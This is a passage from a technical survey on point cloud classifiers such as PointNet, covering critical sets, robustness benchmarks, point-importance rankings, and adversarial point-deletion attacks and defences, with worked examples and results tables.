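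The MaxPool baseline takes the largest value of each feature among a point's neighbours and ignores where those neighbours are. The other four operators use the neighbours' relative positions. One of them, a point-wise network called PointMLP (not the full network of the same name above), also takes a maximum over neighbours, and it was as robust as the operators that average or sum. The baseline's weakness is therefore more likely due to the missing position information than to the maximum.

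The baseline also scored lower on intact PartNet validation clouds, where the overlap between predicted and true parts was 45.4%, compared with 48.1% to 50.8% for the other four. A fairer test would change only the pooling function. Liu and colleagues did this on intact clouds with PosPool, their own operator, and found almost no difference, with 48.5% for both the average and the sum and 48.4% for the maximum. Repeating this comparison on clouds with missing points would show whether the maximum is a weakness in local neighbourhoods.

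A result for local operators would not transfer directly to PointNet, because a local operator takes its maximum over a small neighbourhood, which may have few points left after heavy deletion. PointNet takes one maximum over the whole cloud, where a lost point usually has many possible replacements.

### Scattered and local losses

The counting argument depends on deletions being scattered. If a whole region disappears, the points with the highest values of a feature tend to disappear together, because they lie close to one another. The new maximum may then come from a distant part of the object and be much lower, or the feature may drop to zero.

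ModelNet-C tests this separately by dropping several clusters of neighbouring points. PointNet's advantage disappears:

| Network | Errors relative to DGCNN, scattered drops | Errors relative to DGCNN, local drops |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.500 | 1.072 |
| PointNet++ | 0.641 | 1.802 |
| PCT | 0.528 | 1.000 |
| GDANet | 0.794 | 0.894 |
| RPC | 0.492 | 0.797 |

Of the nine existing architectures, PointNet performs best under scattered drops but ranks sixth under local ones. PointNet++ does even worse under local drops. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its fixed search radius, because points at the edge of a hole lose their neighbours, whereas a network that always takes the nearest remaining points can find others. WOLFMix training lowers PCT's error ratio under local drops to 0.493 but leaves PointNet's at 1.082.

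The other widely used suite, ModelNet40-C, has no uniformly scattered deletion. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced the suite, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ModelNet40 test data at five severities each. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) lists the suite's five density corruptions as occlusion, LiDAR, local density increase, local density decrease and cutout. Both suites remain in use. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on them and on ScanObjectNN-C, a corrupted set of real scans.

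In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) tested ten architectures on a ten-class subset of ModelNet40-C. The architectures averaged about 90% accuracy on clean clouds. Small holes lowered this only slightly, to 88.1% with cutouts and 86.6% with reduced local density. Accuracy fell by about half when whole sides of an object were missing, to 43.4% under occlusion and 36.4% under simulated LiDAR scanning.

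The number of points cannot explain that difference. According to the 2025 description of the benchmark, its occluded and LiDAR clouds still contain 1,024 points each, while the cutout clouds contain fewer. The nearly harmless cutout clouds still cover most of the object, whereas the points in the harmful occluded and LiDAR clouds are poorly distributed over it.

In the same study, PointNet averaged 66.3% across all 15 corruptions, which also include noise, distortion and rotation. PointMLP averaged 76.2%, Point Transformer 77.8% and DGCNN 80.6%. These averages do not isolate missing points, but they show that PointNet's strength against scattered deletion is a poor indicator of its general robustness.

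Training on partial views helps only somewhat. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained every network with an extra loss that rewarded similar features for clean and perturbed versions of an object, including versions without the points hidden from a random camera. Average accuracy rose by 10.5 points under occlusion and 13.4 under LiDAR scanning, but remained only 50% to 54% in both cases. Dang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their final network, whose training included both thinned and occluded clouds, scored 89.5% on 128 points but only 60.7% at the strongest level of occlusion.

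## Sufficient, necessary and important points

Theorem 2 proves that plain PointNet does not need the points outside the critical set. The name "critical set" suggests that the network does need the points inside it, but the theorem does not prove this, and the network often doesn't need them to keep the predicted class.

Researchers use the word "critical" for at least four different things:

| Meaning | Definition | In the five-point example |
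|---|---|---|
| Sufficient for the global feature | a subset T of S with u(T) = u(S) | {a, c, d} |
| Sufficient for the class | a subset T that gets the same predicted class as S | {b} |
| Class-changing | a set D whose deletion changes the predicted class | {a, b} |
| Important | a point with a high score in some ranking | c, if the score is the drop in margin when only that point is deleted |

A set that reproduces u(S) also keeps the class, because the head receives the same input. Many sets keep the class without reproducing u(S). Of the 31 non-empty subsets of the five-point cloud, 21 keep the class and only four reproduce u(S). Sufficiency and necessity are linked because deleting D changes the class exactly when the remaining points are not class-sufficient. In the example, a alone and b alone each keep the class, so no point is necessary for it.

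Mixing up these meanings leads to disagreements. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) calls a point critical if dropping it makes a change of label more likely. Deleting point d raises the margin, so d is not critical in this sense, although it belongs to the critical set. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) reserves the term for points that contribute positively to the prediction. It objects that the max-pooling layer is a poor guide to the "real" critical points because several more layers follow it. The objection is fair if "critical" means important for the class, but it doesn't affect Theorem 2, which holds whatever those later layers compute.

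### Classifying without the critical set

The clearest evidence that the critical set is not necessary still comes from Dovrat and colleagues, who classified only the points outside it. Accuracy was 89.2% on the full clouds and 87.7% on the remaining points, so the network must have classified at least 76.9% of the test clouds correctly both times. For those clouds, deleting the whole critical set did not change the predicted class.

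The number of deleted points is unclear. The average of 429 critical points comes from plain PointNet, but this experiment probably used the full network, whose critical sets may have differed in size.

The result also does not cover deleting only part of the critical set, which can do more harm than deleting all of it. In the five-point example, deleting a and c changes the class. Deleting d and e as well leaves only b and restores the original class, with a margin of 3.5.

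Dovrat and colleagues attribute their result to redundancy. The global feature has 1,024 numbers, and the head outputs only one of 40 classes, so many different global features lead to the same class.

Their learned sampler, S-NET, supports this explanation. This small network is trained to generate a reduced cloud that a fixed PointNet classifies correctly, and a matching step replaces each generated point with the nearest point of the original cloud. With 32 points, PointNet was 34.2 percentage points more accurate on S-NET's selection than on one chosen by farthest point sampling. S-NET achieved this without reproducing u(S). Its selections contained no more of the critical set than random ones did, and their global features were about as far from the original cloud's.

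An attack can also change the class without concentrating on the critical set. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes an attack that alters as few points as possible, and compares the altered points with PointNet's critical points. About 50% were critical, and 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack finds the critical points. But if 42% of a cloud is critical, as in Dovrat and colleagues' measurements, about 42% of randomly selected points would be critical too. If the critical points were also scattered at random, more than 90% of all points would be critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. This comparison is rough because the networks and clouds may differ, but the overlap is not much evidence that the attack favours critical points.

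### Keeping the points that supply the most maxima

The critical set is unordered, so it doesn't determine which 100 points to keep. An obvious way to rank its points is to count how many of the K maxima each one supplies. Dovrat and colleagues tried this on plain PointNet, keeping the points with the highest counts. They compared it with farthest point sampling and with ProgressiveNet, a version of S-NET that ranks every point in a cloud by how useful it is to the classifier.

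| Points kept | Most maxima | Farthest point sampling | ProgressiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 512 | 87.3% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| 256 | 86.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| 128 | 76.0% | 68.1% | 78.2% |
| 64 | 45.6% | 49.4% | 74.4% |
| 32 | 22.5% | 29.7% | 61.0% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 16.3% | 40.0% |

A selection of 512 points can usually include the whole critical set, so by the theorem, accuracy should hardly change. The result for 256 points is more informative because some critical points may have to be left out. In a cloud with 429 critical points, the selection omits 173, each of which supplies the maximum for at least one feature. If there are no ties, between 60% and 83% of the features keep their original value and the rest decrease. Yet accuracy drops by only one percentage point.

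At 64 points or fewer, choosing points by count does worse than farthest point sampling, which spreads the points evenly and so keeps some from every region. This is probably because a point's count includes only the features it supplies, not what happens to the others. If the top-ranked points sit at a few corners and tips, a feature that responds to the middle of the object may have no good replacement point left. ProgressiveNet's much higher accuracy shows that good small subsets exist and that choosing by count doesn't find them.

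The count also doesn't reflect how the head uses each maximum. In the five-point example, a, c and d each supply one maximum, but deleting c does far more harm than deleting a, and deleting d does no harm.

### Class-sufficient sets that survive additions

In each of these experiments, the network classifies one particular subset of the points. If it classifies the subset correctly, that subset is sufficient, but this does not mean that every other point is safe to delete. An adversary may delete only some of the other points, and those that remain may push the network towards a wrong class.

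A guarantee about deletion therefore needs a stronger property. Let y be the predicted class of S, and call a subset C of S class-sufficient under additions if the network predicts y for every T with C ⊆ T ⊆ S. Deleting any combination of points outside C then leaves the predicted class unchanged. The critical set always has this property, since every such T gives the same u. The aim is to find a smaller set with this property.

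In the five-point example, {a, c} is such a set. Eight sets T lie between {a, c} and the full cloud, and their margins range from 4.5 to 7.5. Any or all of the points b, d and e can therefore be deleted without changing the class, although deleting d may change the scores. The critical set {a, c, d} allows only b and e to be deleted.

The set {b} shows why the additions need checking. On its own, b has features (8, 2, 1) and a margin of 3.5. Adding d raises the second feature to 3 and the third to 6. The third feature counts against the class, so the margin falls to 8 + 3 − 6 − 5.5 = −0.5. The prediction is therefore wrong with b and d, although it is correct with b alone and with all five points.

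The check would be unnecessary if raising an entry of u never lowered the margin. Adding points can only raise entries of u, so any class-sufficient set would keep its predicted class when points were added. But no useful classifier can have this property for every class. If higher features always favour "chair" over "table", adding points to a table can only move it towards "chair". For example, the network that Dovrat and colleagues trained on 32-point clouds did much worse on the full clouds, and adding the remaining points turned a right answer into a wrong one for at least 35.6% of the objects.

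Checking every T is infeasible for a real cloud, because the number of such sets doubles with each point outside C. But each entry u_j(T) lies between u_j(C) and u_j(S), so it is enough to show that the margin stays positive over that whole range of feature vectors. For {a, c}, the range runs from (9, 7, 3) to (9, 7, 6). Only the third feature varies, and the margin is lowest, at 4.5, when that feature equals 6. For the critical set, the range is the single vector u(S), so there is nothing to check.

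The shortcut can miss valid sets. In the example, {a} alone keeps a positive margin whichever other points are added, and the lowest margin is 0.5. The shortcut rejects {a} because its range, from (9, 1, 2) to (9, 7, 6), includes (9, 1, 6), where the margin is −1.5. No subset of the cloud produces that vector, because only d raises the third feature to 6, and d also raises the second to 3. The shortcut misses this connection because it considers each feature separately.

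A deletion can change the class only if it removes at least one point from every set that survives additions. Otherwise, the remaining points would contain such a set and keep the class. In the example, {a} and {b, c} both survive additions, so a deletion that changes the class must include a and at least one of b and c. The only pairs whose deletion changes the class are {a, b} and {a, c}.

### The Critical Points Layer

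Engineers have shrunk point clouds before classification by counting the maxima each point supplies. The Critical Points Layer of Nezhadarya and colleagues selects points and also ranks them. For their Raspberry Pi classifier, Meyer and Reitmann trained this layer together with a PointNet on ModelNet40, then froze it and used it as a separate filter. The filter selects points by the maxima of its own features, which are trained to suit the classifier that follows it.

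With the layer's output set to 64 points, the pair reached 88.36% accuracy. A PointNet trained on 64 randomly chosen points reached 89.01%, and one trained on all 1,024 reached 91.09%. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance, so these results don't show that the layer's choice of points helped. The layer selected 128 points in 1.96 milliseconds, compared with 5.73 milliseconds for farthest point sampling, but random sampling takes about 0.03 milliseconds or less.

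The random baseline varies considerably between studies. Dovrat and colleagues also trained a PointNet on 64 random points per cloud and got only 81.5%, so the layer might look better in a different training set-up. The experiment is also a weak test of the ranking, because the layer found fewer than the 64 distinct points requested, kept them all and filled the remaining places with copies.

Meyer and Reitmann also compared the layer's selection with that of LIME-3D, a method that removes clusters of points and measures how the output changes. On three airplanes and three human figures, the layer's points were on average farther than random points from those that LIME-3D marked as supporting the prediction. Geometry may partly explain this, because the layer tends to select extremities such as wing edges, while a random sample covers the whole object and so has some points near any marked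 region. Still, the two methods chose noticeably different points, although both are meant to find the important ones.

### Discarding the most influential points

*Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (Levi and Gilboa, 2023) uses the same count for the opposite purpose. Its method, also known as Critical Points++, discards the points that supply the most maxima, because stray points far from the object tend to supply many maxima and a high count can therefore be a sign of corruption.

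The method runs the network once and divides each point's count by the total, which gives shares p_i that add up to 1. It then computes the normalised entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln n,

which is 1 if all n points have equal shares and 0 if one point supplies every maximum. The method keeps the H·n points with the lowest counts, rounded down, and classifies those in a second pass. The more a few points dominate, the more it discards. In a cloud of 1,024 points with 429 critical ones, H is at most ln 429 / ln 1024 ≈ 0.874, so it would discard at least 129 points. During training, the network sees clouds cropped in the same way, to between 256 and 1,024 of their least influential points.

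One test bears directly on sufficiency. Levi and Gilboa trained and tested one classifier on the 600 most influential points of each cloud and another on the 600 least influential. On clean clouds, the two scored 91.1% and 91.0%. With outliers scattered around the object, the first fell to 43.2%, while the second still scored 90.3%. An average cloud has 595 non-critical points, so its 600 least influential points would be almost exactly the non-critical ones. A network trained on such points loses almost no accuracy on clean data.

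The full method also helps against missing points. Under the random drops in ModelNet-C, DGCNN's accuracy falls to about 75%, while the refocused version scored 89.1%. Much of this gain may come from training on clouds of varying size, since that test has no outliers to remove. Accuracy on clean clouds fell from 92.6% to 91.6%. Against an attack that shifts points along the surface, the method reduced the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 37.5% for DGCNN, but only from 99.8% to 72.0% for PointNet.

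### Actual and potential contribution

Most of the tests so far keep a subset of the points and classify it, which measures sufficiency. Testing whether a ranking identifies necessary points requires deleting the top-ranked ones. A ranking can do well in one test and badly in the other, because keeping a point that has a close substitute is useful but deleting it has little effect.

Levi and Gilboa (2024) ran the deletion test on the whole ModelNet40 test set. They removed 10% to 90% of the points in each cloud, most important first, and summarised the results by the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means deleting the points ranked most important reduced accuracy more.

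| Order of deletion | Score for PointNet |
|---|---|
| Random | 68.65 |
| Critical points first | 64.08 |
| Largest gradients first | 61.95 |
| LIME, better of two settings | 50.68 |
| Largest feature sum first | 39.20 |

Deleting the critical points first harms the network barely more than deleting points at random, which agrees with the complement experiment. Levi and Gilboa attribute this weak result to ties. Their version of the measure gives every critical point a 1 and every other point a 0, so the order of the remaining points is arbitrary after the critical points are deleted. The order within the critical set is also arbitrary, so the test does not show how well a count of maxima would do.

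The best ranking in the table is their own measure, which adds up the absolute values of a point's features before pooling:

score(x) = Σ_j |h_j(x)|.

They describe it as a point's potential contribution, as opposed to its actual contribution in a particular cloud. A point just below the maximum in many features contributes nothing to u(S) while the points that attain those maxima are present, but it would supply the maxima if they were deleted. It therefore gets a high score, while its count-based and gradient-based scores are zero.

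In the five-point example, the feature sums are 12 for a, 11 for b, c and d, and 10 for e. Point b supplies no maximum, so a ranking by counts would put it behind all the critical points. Yet {a, b} is the most harmful pair to delete, and a ranking by feature sum puts b just behind a, tied with c and d. In a real cloud, neighbouring points have similar features and therefore similar sums. Deleting the points with the highest sums first probably removes those that supply the maxima together with their nearest substitutes, which would explain why it does so much more damage than deleting the critical set.

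The feature sum is also smoother across the surface because it depends only on a point's position, so adding or removing other points doesn't change it. Critical status can jump from 1 to 0 between two adjacent points, and Levi and Gilboa prove that these jumps become steeper as the sampling gets denser.

On DGCNN, LIME ranked points better than the feature sum (34.80 against 41.05), but it took up to 50 seconds per cloud, compared with a few microseconds for the feature sum. Because the feature sum ignores the head, it also cannot distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. Points c and d both have a sum of 11, but deleting c nearly changes the class, while deleting d makes the prediction safer.

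## Attacks that choose which points to delete

An attacker looks for the set of k points whose deletion lowers the margin the most. Trying every set would take far too long, so the main attacks are greedy. They score the points, delete those with the highest scores, and repeat the process on the remaining points. The accuracy left afterwards is an upper bound on accuracy under worst-case deletion, because a better search might find more harmful sets.

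Most of these are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* defines a black-box attack as one that uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

### Saliency maps

The best-known score comes from Zheng and colleagues, who define a point's contribution as how much the network's loss increases when that point is deleted. The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Running the network once without each point would measure every contribution directly, but choosing 200 of 1,024 points one at a time this way would take about three minutes per cloud at the speed Qi and colleagues reported. A saliency map instead estimates all the contributions from one gradient computation.

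Deletion has no gradient, because a point is either in the cloud or not. Zheng and colleagues therefore replace it with a continuous movement of the point towards the centre of the cloud. They reason that the outer points carry the shape, while a point at the centre looks the same in every cloud and so reveals little about the class. The attack has five steps:

1. Find the centre c by taking the median of the x, y and z coordinates separately. Outliers affect a median less than a mean.
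2. Compute each point's distance r from the centre.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss L with respect to the point's coordinates, and take its component in the outward direction: ∂L/∂r = g · (x − c) / r.
4. Give the point the score s = −(∂L/∂r) · r^(1+α), with α = 1.
5. Delete the five points with the highest scores and return to step 1, until the chosen number of points is gone.

The score has a minus sign because moving inwards reduces r. A positive score means the loss rises as the point approaches the centre. If the slope stayed constant all the way to the centre, the total rise would be −(∂L/∂r) · r, which is the score with α = 0. Setting α = 1 multiplies this by r again, which favours points far from the centre. Zheng and colleagues chose this value by experiment and found that larger values made the attack slightly weaker.

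They also checked whether moving points to the centre has the same effect as deleting them. They made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of the 1,024 points in one cloud and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same class in more than 95% of pairs, whether they chose the points at random, by a farthest-point rule or by saliency. The random pairs are weaker evidence than the saliency pairs, because losing 100 random points rarely changes the class anyway. But the check compares deletion with the complete move, while the saliency score uses only the slope at the start of the move. As with zero-padding, a moved point can still affect plain PointNet if the centre lies outside the upper-bound shape of the remaining points.

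### Why non-critical points score zero

In plain PointNet, the loss depends on the points only through u(S). Take a point x whose value is strictly below the maximum for every feature. Because h is continuous, a small enough movement of x leaves all its values below the maxima, so u(S) and the loss stay the same. The gradient at x is zero, and so is its saliency score. For a critical point, ties aside, the chain rule gives

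∂L/∂x = Σ_{j ∈ J(x)} (∂L/∂u_j) · ∇h_j(x),

where J(x) is the set of features whose maximum x supplies.

A saliency map of plain PointNet can only distinguish between critical points, because the others have no effect on the output. In the average cloud that Dovrat and colleagues measured, those other 595 points all score zero. Critical points that count against the correct class can have negative scores, which rank them below the points that have no effect.

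The formula also leaves out the second-highest value of each feature, which determines how far the feature falls when the point with the highest value is deleted. It instead measures how fast the feature changes as that point moves. In the five-point example, deleting a lowers the first feature by 1 and deleting c lowers the second by 4, but the gradient could still give a the higher score if h₁ is steep near a.

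In that example, {a, b} is the worst pair to delete, with a margin of −1.5, but b scores zero as long as a is present. If a and c both have positive scores, an attack that takes the top two points from a single map cannot choose {a, b}. Once a is deleted, b supplies the first maximum and can receive a nonzero score, so the attack has to recompute the scores.

An attack that recomputes after each deletion can also miss the worst pair. Suppose the attacker measures the exact effect of each single deletion and always deletes the most harmful point. Deleting c first lowers the margin to 0.5, and deleting a next lowers it to −0.5. This changes the class, but deleting a and b would have lowered the margin to −1.5. If the constant in the margin were 4.5 instead of 5.5, every margin would be 1 higher. The greedy attack would then end at 0.5 and fail to change the class, while deleting a and b would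 still change it, with a margin of −0.5.

In the full PointNet, the gradient also passes through the alignment networks, so a point can have a non-zero score without supplying any maximum in the final pooling layer.

*Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) treats the same zero gradients as protection. An attack that shifts points along their gradients cannot move the points that max pooling does not select. Deleting the most salient points, which would be an attack on an intact cloud, can therefore be a defence against shifted points. It removes points the attacker may have shifted, and the untouched points that take their place can still represent the object's shape.

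### What 200 deletions do

Zheng and colleagues ran their attack on three networks, using ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points. For PointNet, they also tested deletion rules based on the critical set. The most harmful rule was to count how many maxima each point supplies, delete the points with the highest counts and then recount.

| Points deleted (up to 200) | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
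| Random | 87.7% | 88–90% | 89–91% |
| Most maxima supplied | 58.1% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Highest saliency | 44.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Lowest saliency | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% |

The counting rule lowers PointNet's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points more than random deletion does. In Dovrat and colleagues' test, deleting the whole critical set at once lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The difference is probably due to the recounting, because repeated rounds also delete the non-critical points that can substitute for critical ones, while a single deletion of the critical set leaves them all in place. Levi and Gilboa also used a fixed ranking when they tested deleting critical points first, which did little more harm than random deletion.

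Deleting points by saliency lowers accuracy more than deleting them by count, probably because only saliency takes the head into account. Counts also ignore the effect of the alignment networks, which may explain some of the difference. The difference is larger on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to point clouds, where PointNet scored 94.8% after random deletion, 80.0% after deletion by count and 49.2% after deletion by saliency. On ModelNet40, deleting 600 points from each cloud by saliency reduced PointNet's accuracy to almost zero.

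Deleting the points with the lowest scores raised accuracy on all three networks, by about two percentage points for PointNet. These points are scattered over the object, and Zheng and colleagues compare removing them to denoising. But the score is computed from a loss that uses the correct label, so the procedure selects deletions that push the network towards the right answer. In this form, it could not denoise a cloud whose class is unknown.

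### Iterative Salience Occlusion

Wicker and Kwiatkowska look for the smallest deletion that changes the class, rather than the most harmful deletion of a given size. Their algorithm, Iterative Salience Occlusion, works as follows:

1. Compute the critical set of the current cloud and put its points in some order.
2. Go through the list and delete each point, unless deleting it would raise the network's confidence in the correct class. Stop when the class changes.
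3. If the list runs out first, compute the new critical set and continue.
4. After the class has changed, put back every deleted point whose return leaves the class wrong.
5. If time remains, start again from the full cloud with a different order.

A greedy search can delete more points than it needs to, so it helps to try putting points back. Suppose a search on the five-point example had deleted a, b and c. Returning c gives a margin of −1.5, so the class is still wrong and c didn't need to be deleted. Returning a or b as well would restore the correct class, so the final deleted set is {a, b}. If the algorithm tried to return b first, it would end with {a, c} instead. The result depends on the order in which points are returned, which is one reason to repeat the search.

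Wicker and Kwiatkowska ran the algorithm on the same test objects they used for random deletions. They allowed it five seconds per object on ModelNet40 and two seconds on ModelNet10, a smaller version with ten classes.

| Points deleted | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet, ModelNet10 | PointNet, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 17.9% | 27% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 5% | 37.5% |
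| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting 25% of the points at random left PointNet with 79.4% accuracy on ModelNet40, so the choice of points accounts for a difference of more than 60 percentage points. VoxNet did even worse, with its accuracy on ModelNet40 falling to zero after the attack removed at most 6.5% of the occupied input. PointNet held up better on the KITTI objects, perhaps because that task has only three classes.

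Some objects are misclassified after far fewer deletions. PointNet classified a man in a winter coat and hat as a plant after the attack removed 32 of 2,048 points, or 1.6%. Removing 26 points changed another object's predicted class from car to sofa. These are selected cases, and the table is a better guide to the typical object.

The attack also works without access to the weights, because the single-removal test can find critical points from the network's outputs alone. On KITTI, this black-box version reduced PointNet's accuracy by the same amount as the white-box version, but took an average of 24 seconds per object instead of 5. Wicker and Kwiatkowska claim that the algorithm can act as a verifier if it tries every order of deletion, but if a search limited to a few seconds fails, a successful attack may still exist.

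### Scoring points by the gap to the next value

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, designed a score for PointNet that includes the second-highest value. Let p be the network's output for the correct class and v_j the second-highest value of feature j. The score of a point x is

I(x) = Σ_{j ∈ J(x)} (∂p/∂u_j) · (u_j − v_j).

Each term multiplies the effect of a feature on the correct class by the amount the feature would fall if x were deleted. The attack deletes the highest-scoring point, recomputes all the scores and repeats. In the five-point example, with the margin as the output, the scores are 1 for a, 4 for c and −1 for d. These scores equal the drops in margin from deleting each point alone because the head is linear, but in a real network they would be approximations.

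| Points deleted | PointNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% |
| 20 | 83.9% |
| 40 | 78.9% |
| 100 | 69.3% |
| 200 | 67.6% |

The attack is much stronger than random deletion but weaker than the saliency attack. After 200 deletions, PointNet's accuracy is 67.6%, compared with 44.3% under the saliency attack, which uses more information and recomputes its scores after every deletion. The two groups also trained their own networks, which may explain part of the difference.

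The substitutes may explain more of it. When a point has a close neighbour with nearly the same features, the gap u_j − v_j is small and the point gets a low score, so an attack that measures the gap tends to leave densely covered regions alone. A saliency score doesn't include the gap, so an attack that uses one can keep deleting points from the same region until no good substitute is left. Zheng and colleagues report that the points their attack deletes always form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. The pair {a, b} is a small example of such a cluster, and an attack that measures the gap deletes c first. Running both attacks on the same trained network would test this explanation.

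### Choosing points without the target network

If deletions chosen for one network also harmed others, an attacker could prepare them on a substitute network. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) tested this by deleting 100 of 1,024 points, choosing them by saliency. The other networks included PointConv, which applies a form of convolution to neighbouring points.

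Naderi and colleagues also built an attack that uses only the geometry of the cloud. For each point it computes 14 features, including the distance from its neighbours' weighted average (which is large at edges and corners), the distance from the centre of the cloud and the number of points within a radius of 0.1. A linear regression predicts the point's saliency from these features. They fitted the regression to saliency scores from PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, averaged the coefficients, and deleted the points with the highest predicted saliency. The attacker needs some trained networks to fit the regression, but not the target network or its outputs.

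| How the 100 points were chosen | Errors, PointNet | Errors, PointNet++ | Errors, DGCNN | Errors, PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.8% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| Saliency on PointNet | 40.0% | 17.9% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| Saliency on the target network | 40.0% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| Geometry only | 21.8% | 17.5% | 22.1% | 18.1% |

Naderi and colleagues call these percentages success rates, but they include clouds that the network already misclassified before the attack. PointConv, for instance, was wrong on 11.5% of intact clouds. The random row is therefore the right baseline. Compared with random deletion, deletions chosen for PointNet raise the error rate by 26 percentage points on PointNet itself, but by only 5 to 7 on the other networks. Transfer in this test was thus much weaker than the direct attack, although Zheng and colleagues describe the transfer from PointNet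 to PointNet++ and DGCNN as substantial.

The geometric attack compares better with saliency on the other networks than on PointNet. PointConv is the fairest test, because its saliency scores were not used in the regression. On PointConv, the geometric attack caused an error rate of 18.1%, compared with 22.0% for saliency computed on PointConv itself, and took 0.06 seconds per cloud instead of 1.41. Naderi and colleagues also found that more than half of the 200 points with the highest predicted scores were among the 200 with the highest actual scores, compared with about 20% by chance.

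Whether deleting a point is harmful therefore depends partly on the object, not just on the network. Keeping the weights secret considerably weakens attacks on PointNet but protects the other three networks much less.

### Defences and how an attacker can respond

One group of defences cleans or restores the cloud before classification. Simple random sampling discards some points at random, and statistical outlier removal discards points that are unusually far from their neighbours. Naderi and colleagues tested both on PointConv, along with *DUP-Net* (2018) and IF-Defense, which restores the object's surface with a learned model of shapes:

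| Defence | Accuracy on intact clouds | Accuracy after 100 saliency deletions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| Simple random sampling | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Statistical outlier removal | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| DUP-Net | 78.7% | 63.8% |
| IF-Defense | 87.7% | 84.4% |

Three of the four defences made the result worse. They discard more points from a cloud that has already lost important ones. DUP-Net then adds points, but according to *3D-ANC* (2025), its reconstruction cannot restore missing parts. IF-Defense recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, Naderi and colleagues apparently computed the saliency scores on PointConv alone, and an attacker could instead choose points by their effect on the whole pipeline, including the restoration. Sun and colleagues adapted an attack to DUP-Net and reduced accuracy to zero by shifting points, which is a reason not to rely on results from attacks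 that ignore the defence.

Zhang and colleagues try to detect and reject attacked clouds. They add random noise to a cloud many times and measure how much the class probabilities vary, because an attacked cloud tends to give less stable outputs. With a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of intact clouds, the method caught 65.7% of clouds missing 20 points but only 54.3% of those missing 40. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack to evade their detector. It mostly failed, but it shifted points rather than deleting them.

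Other defences change the training. *PointCutMix* (2021) trains networks on mixtures of two point clouds. With 200 points deleted, PointNet++ scored 86.2% or 88.0%, depending on the type of mixing, compared with 69.0% without it. RS-CNN, another network that uses local neighbourhoods, improved from 57.0% to about 83%. The baseline figures come from the IF-Defense paper, so the two sets of results may use different attacked clouds. An attacker can respond by computing new saliency scores on the retrained network. A test that reuses deletions chosen for the old network would overstate the improvement, because these deletions transfer poorly.

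*APC* (2026) trains its defence on saliency deletions and two attacks that shift points, and also uses deletion as one of its test attacks. Training on an attack is a sensible way to resist it, but an attacker can choose points by another rule, such as Iterative Salience Occlusion. Good results against saliency deletions would not show that the defence resists that attack too.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

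Deletion remains a standard test, and recent papers on defences still report large losses for undefended networks. In *3D-ANC*, a drop attack lowers an ordinary PointNet's accuracy from 86.2% to 65.0%. Training that keeps the features of different classes far apart raises accuracy under attack to 80.4%, without lowering accuracy on intact clouds.

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) adds learned prompts, which are extra inputs that steer a trained model. With a text prompt, accuracy after 200 deletions rises from 53.0% to 70.5%. Most of this gain is not specific to deletion, because accuracy on intact clouds also rises, from 71.0% to 86.2%. The attack still lowers accuracy by 15.6 percentage points, down from 18.0.

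Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, report much smaller losses. They deleted the 100 most salient of 2,048 points and tested five networks on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a set of real scans with clutter and missing parts.

| Network | ModelNet40, intact | ModelNet40, attacked | ScanObjectNN, intact | ScanObjectNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.0% | 87.9% | 67.8% | 65.1% |
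| PointNet++ | 91.3% | 89.4% | 79.5% | 77.8% |
| DGCNN | 91.4% | 89.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% |
| CurveNet | 90.3% | 89.3% | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| PointMLP | 89.7% | 88.9% | 78.9% | 78.0% |

These small losses can't be due to newer architectures, because PointNet, the oldest of the five, loses only about two percentage points of accuracy on ModelNet40. In contrast, PointNet's accuracy fell to 60.0% after 100 deletions under Naderi and colleagues' attack. Their clouds had 1,024 points, so the attack removed twice the share of the cloud and left fewer nearby points to substitute for the deleted ones.

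The number of rounds may matter even more. Naderi and colleagues recomputed the scores after every ten deletions. Alonso and colleagues say only that their attack removes the points with the largest scores, so they may have computed the scores just once. If so, all the substitutes outside the critical set would remain in plain PointNet. A reported accuracy is hard to interpret without the size of the cloud, the number of deletions and the number of rounds.

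The same attack can give different results on separately trained networks. After repeated saliency scoring was used to delete 200 of 1,024 points, PointNet's accuracy was 44.3% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and 33.0% in Naderi and colleagues'. DGCNN did better than PointNet++ in the first experiment (64.2% against 58.5%) but worse in the second (56.5% against 61.8%).

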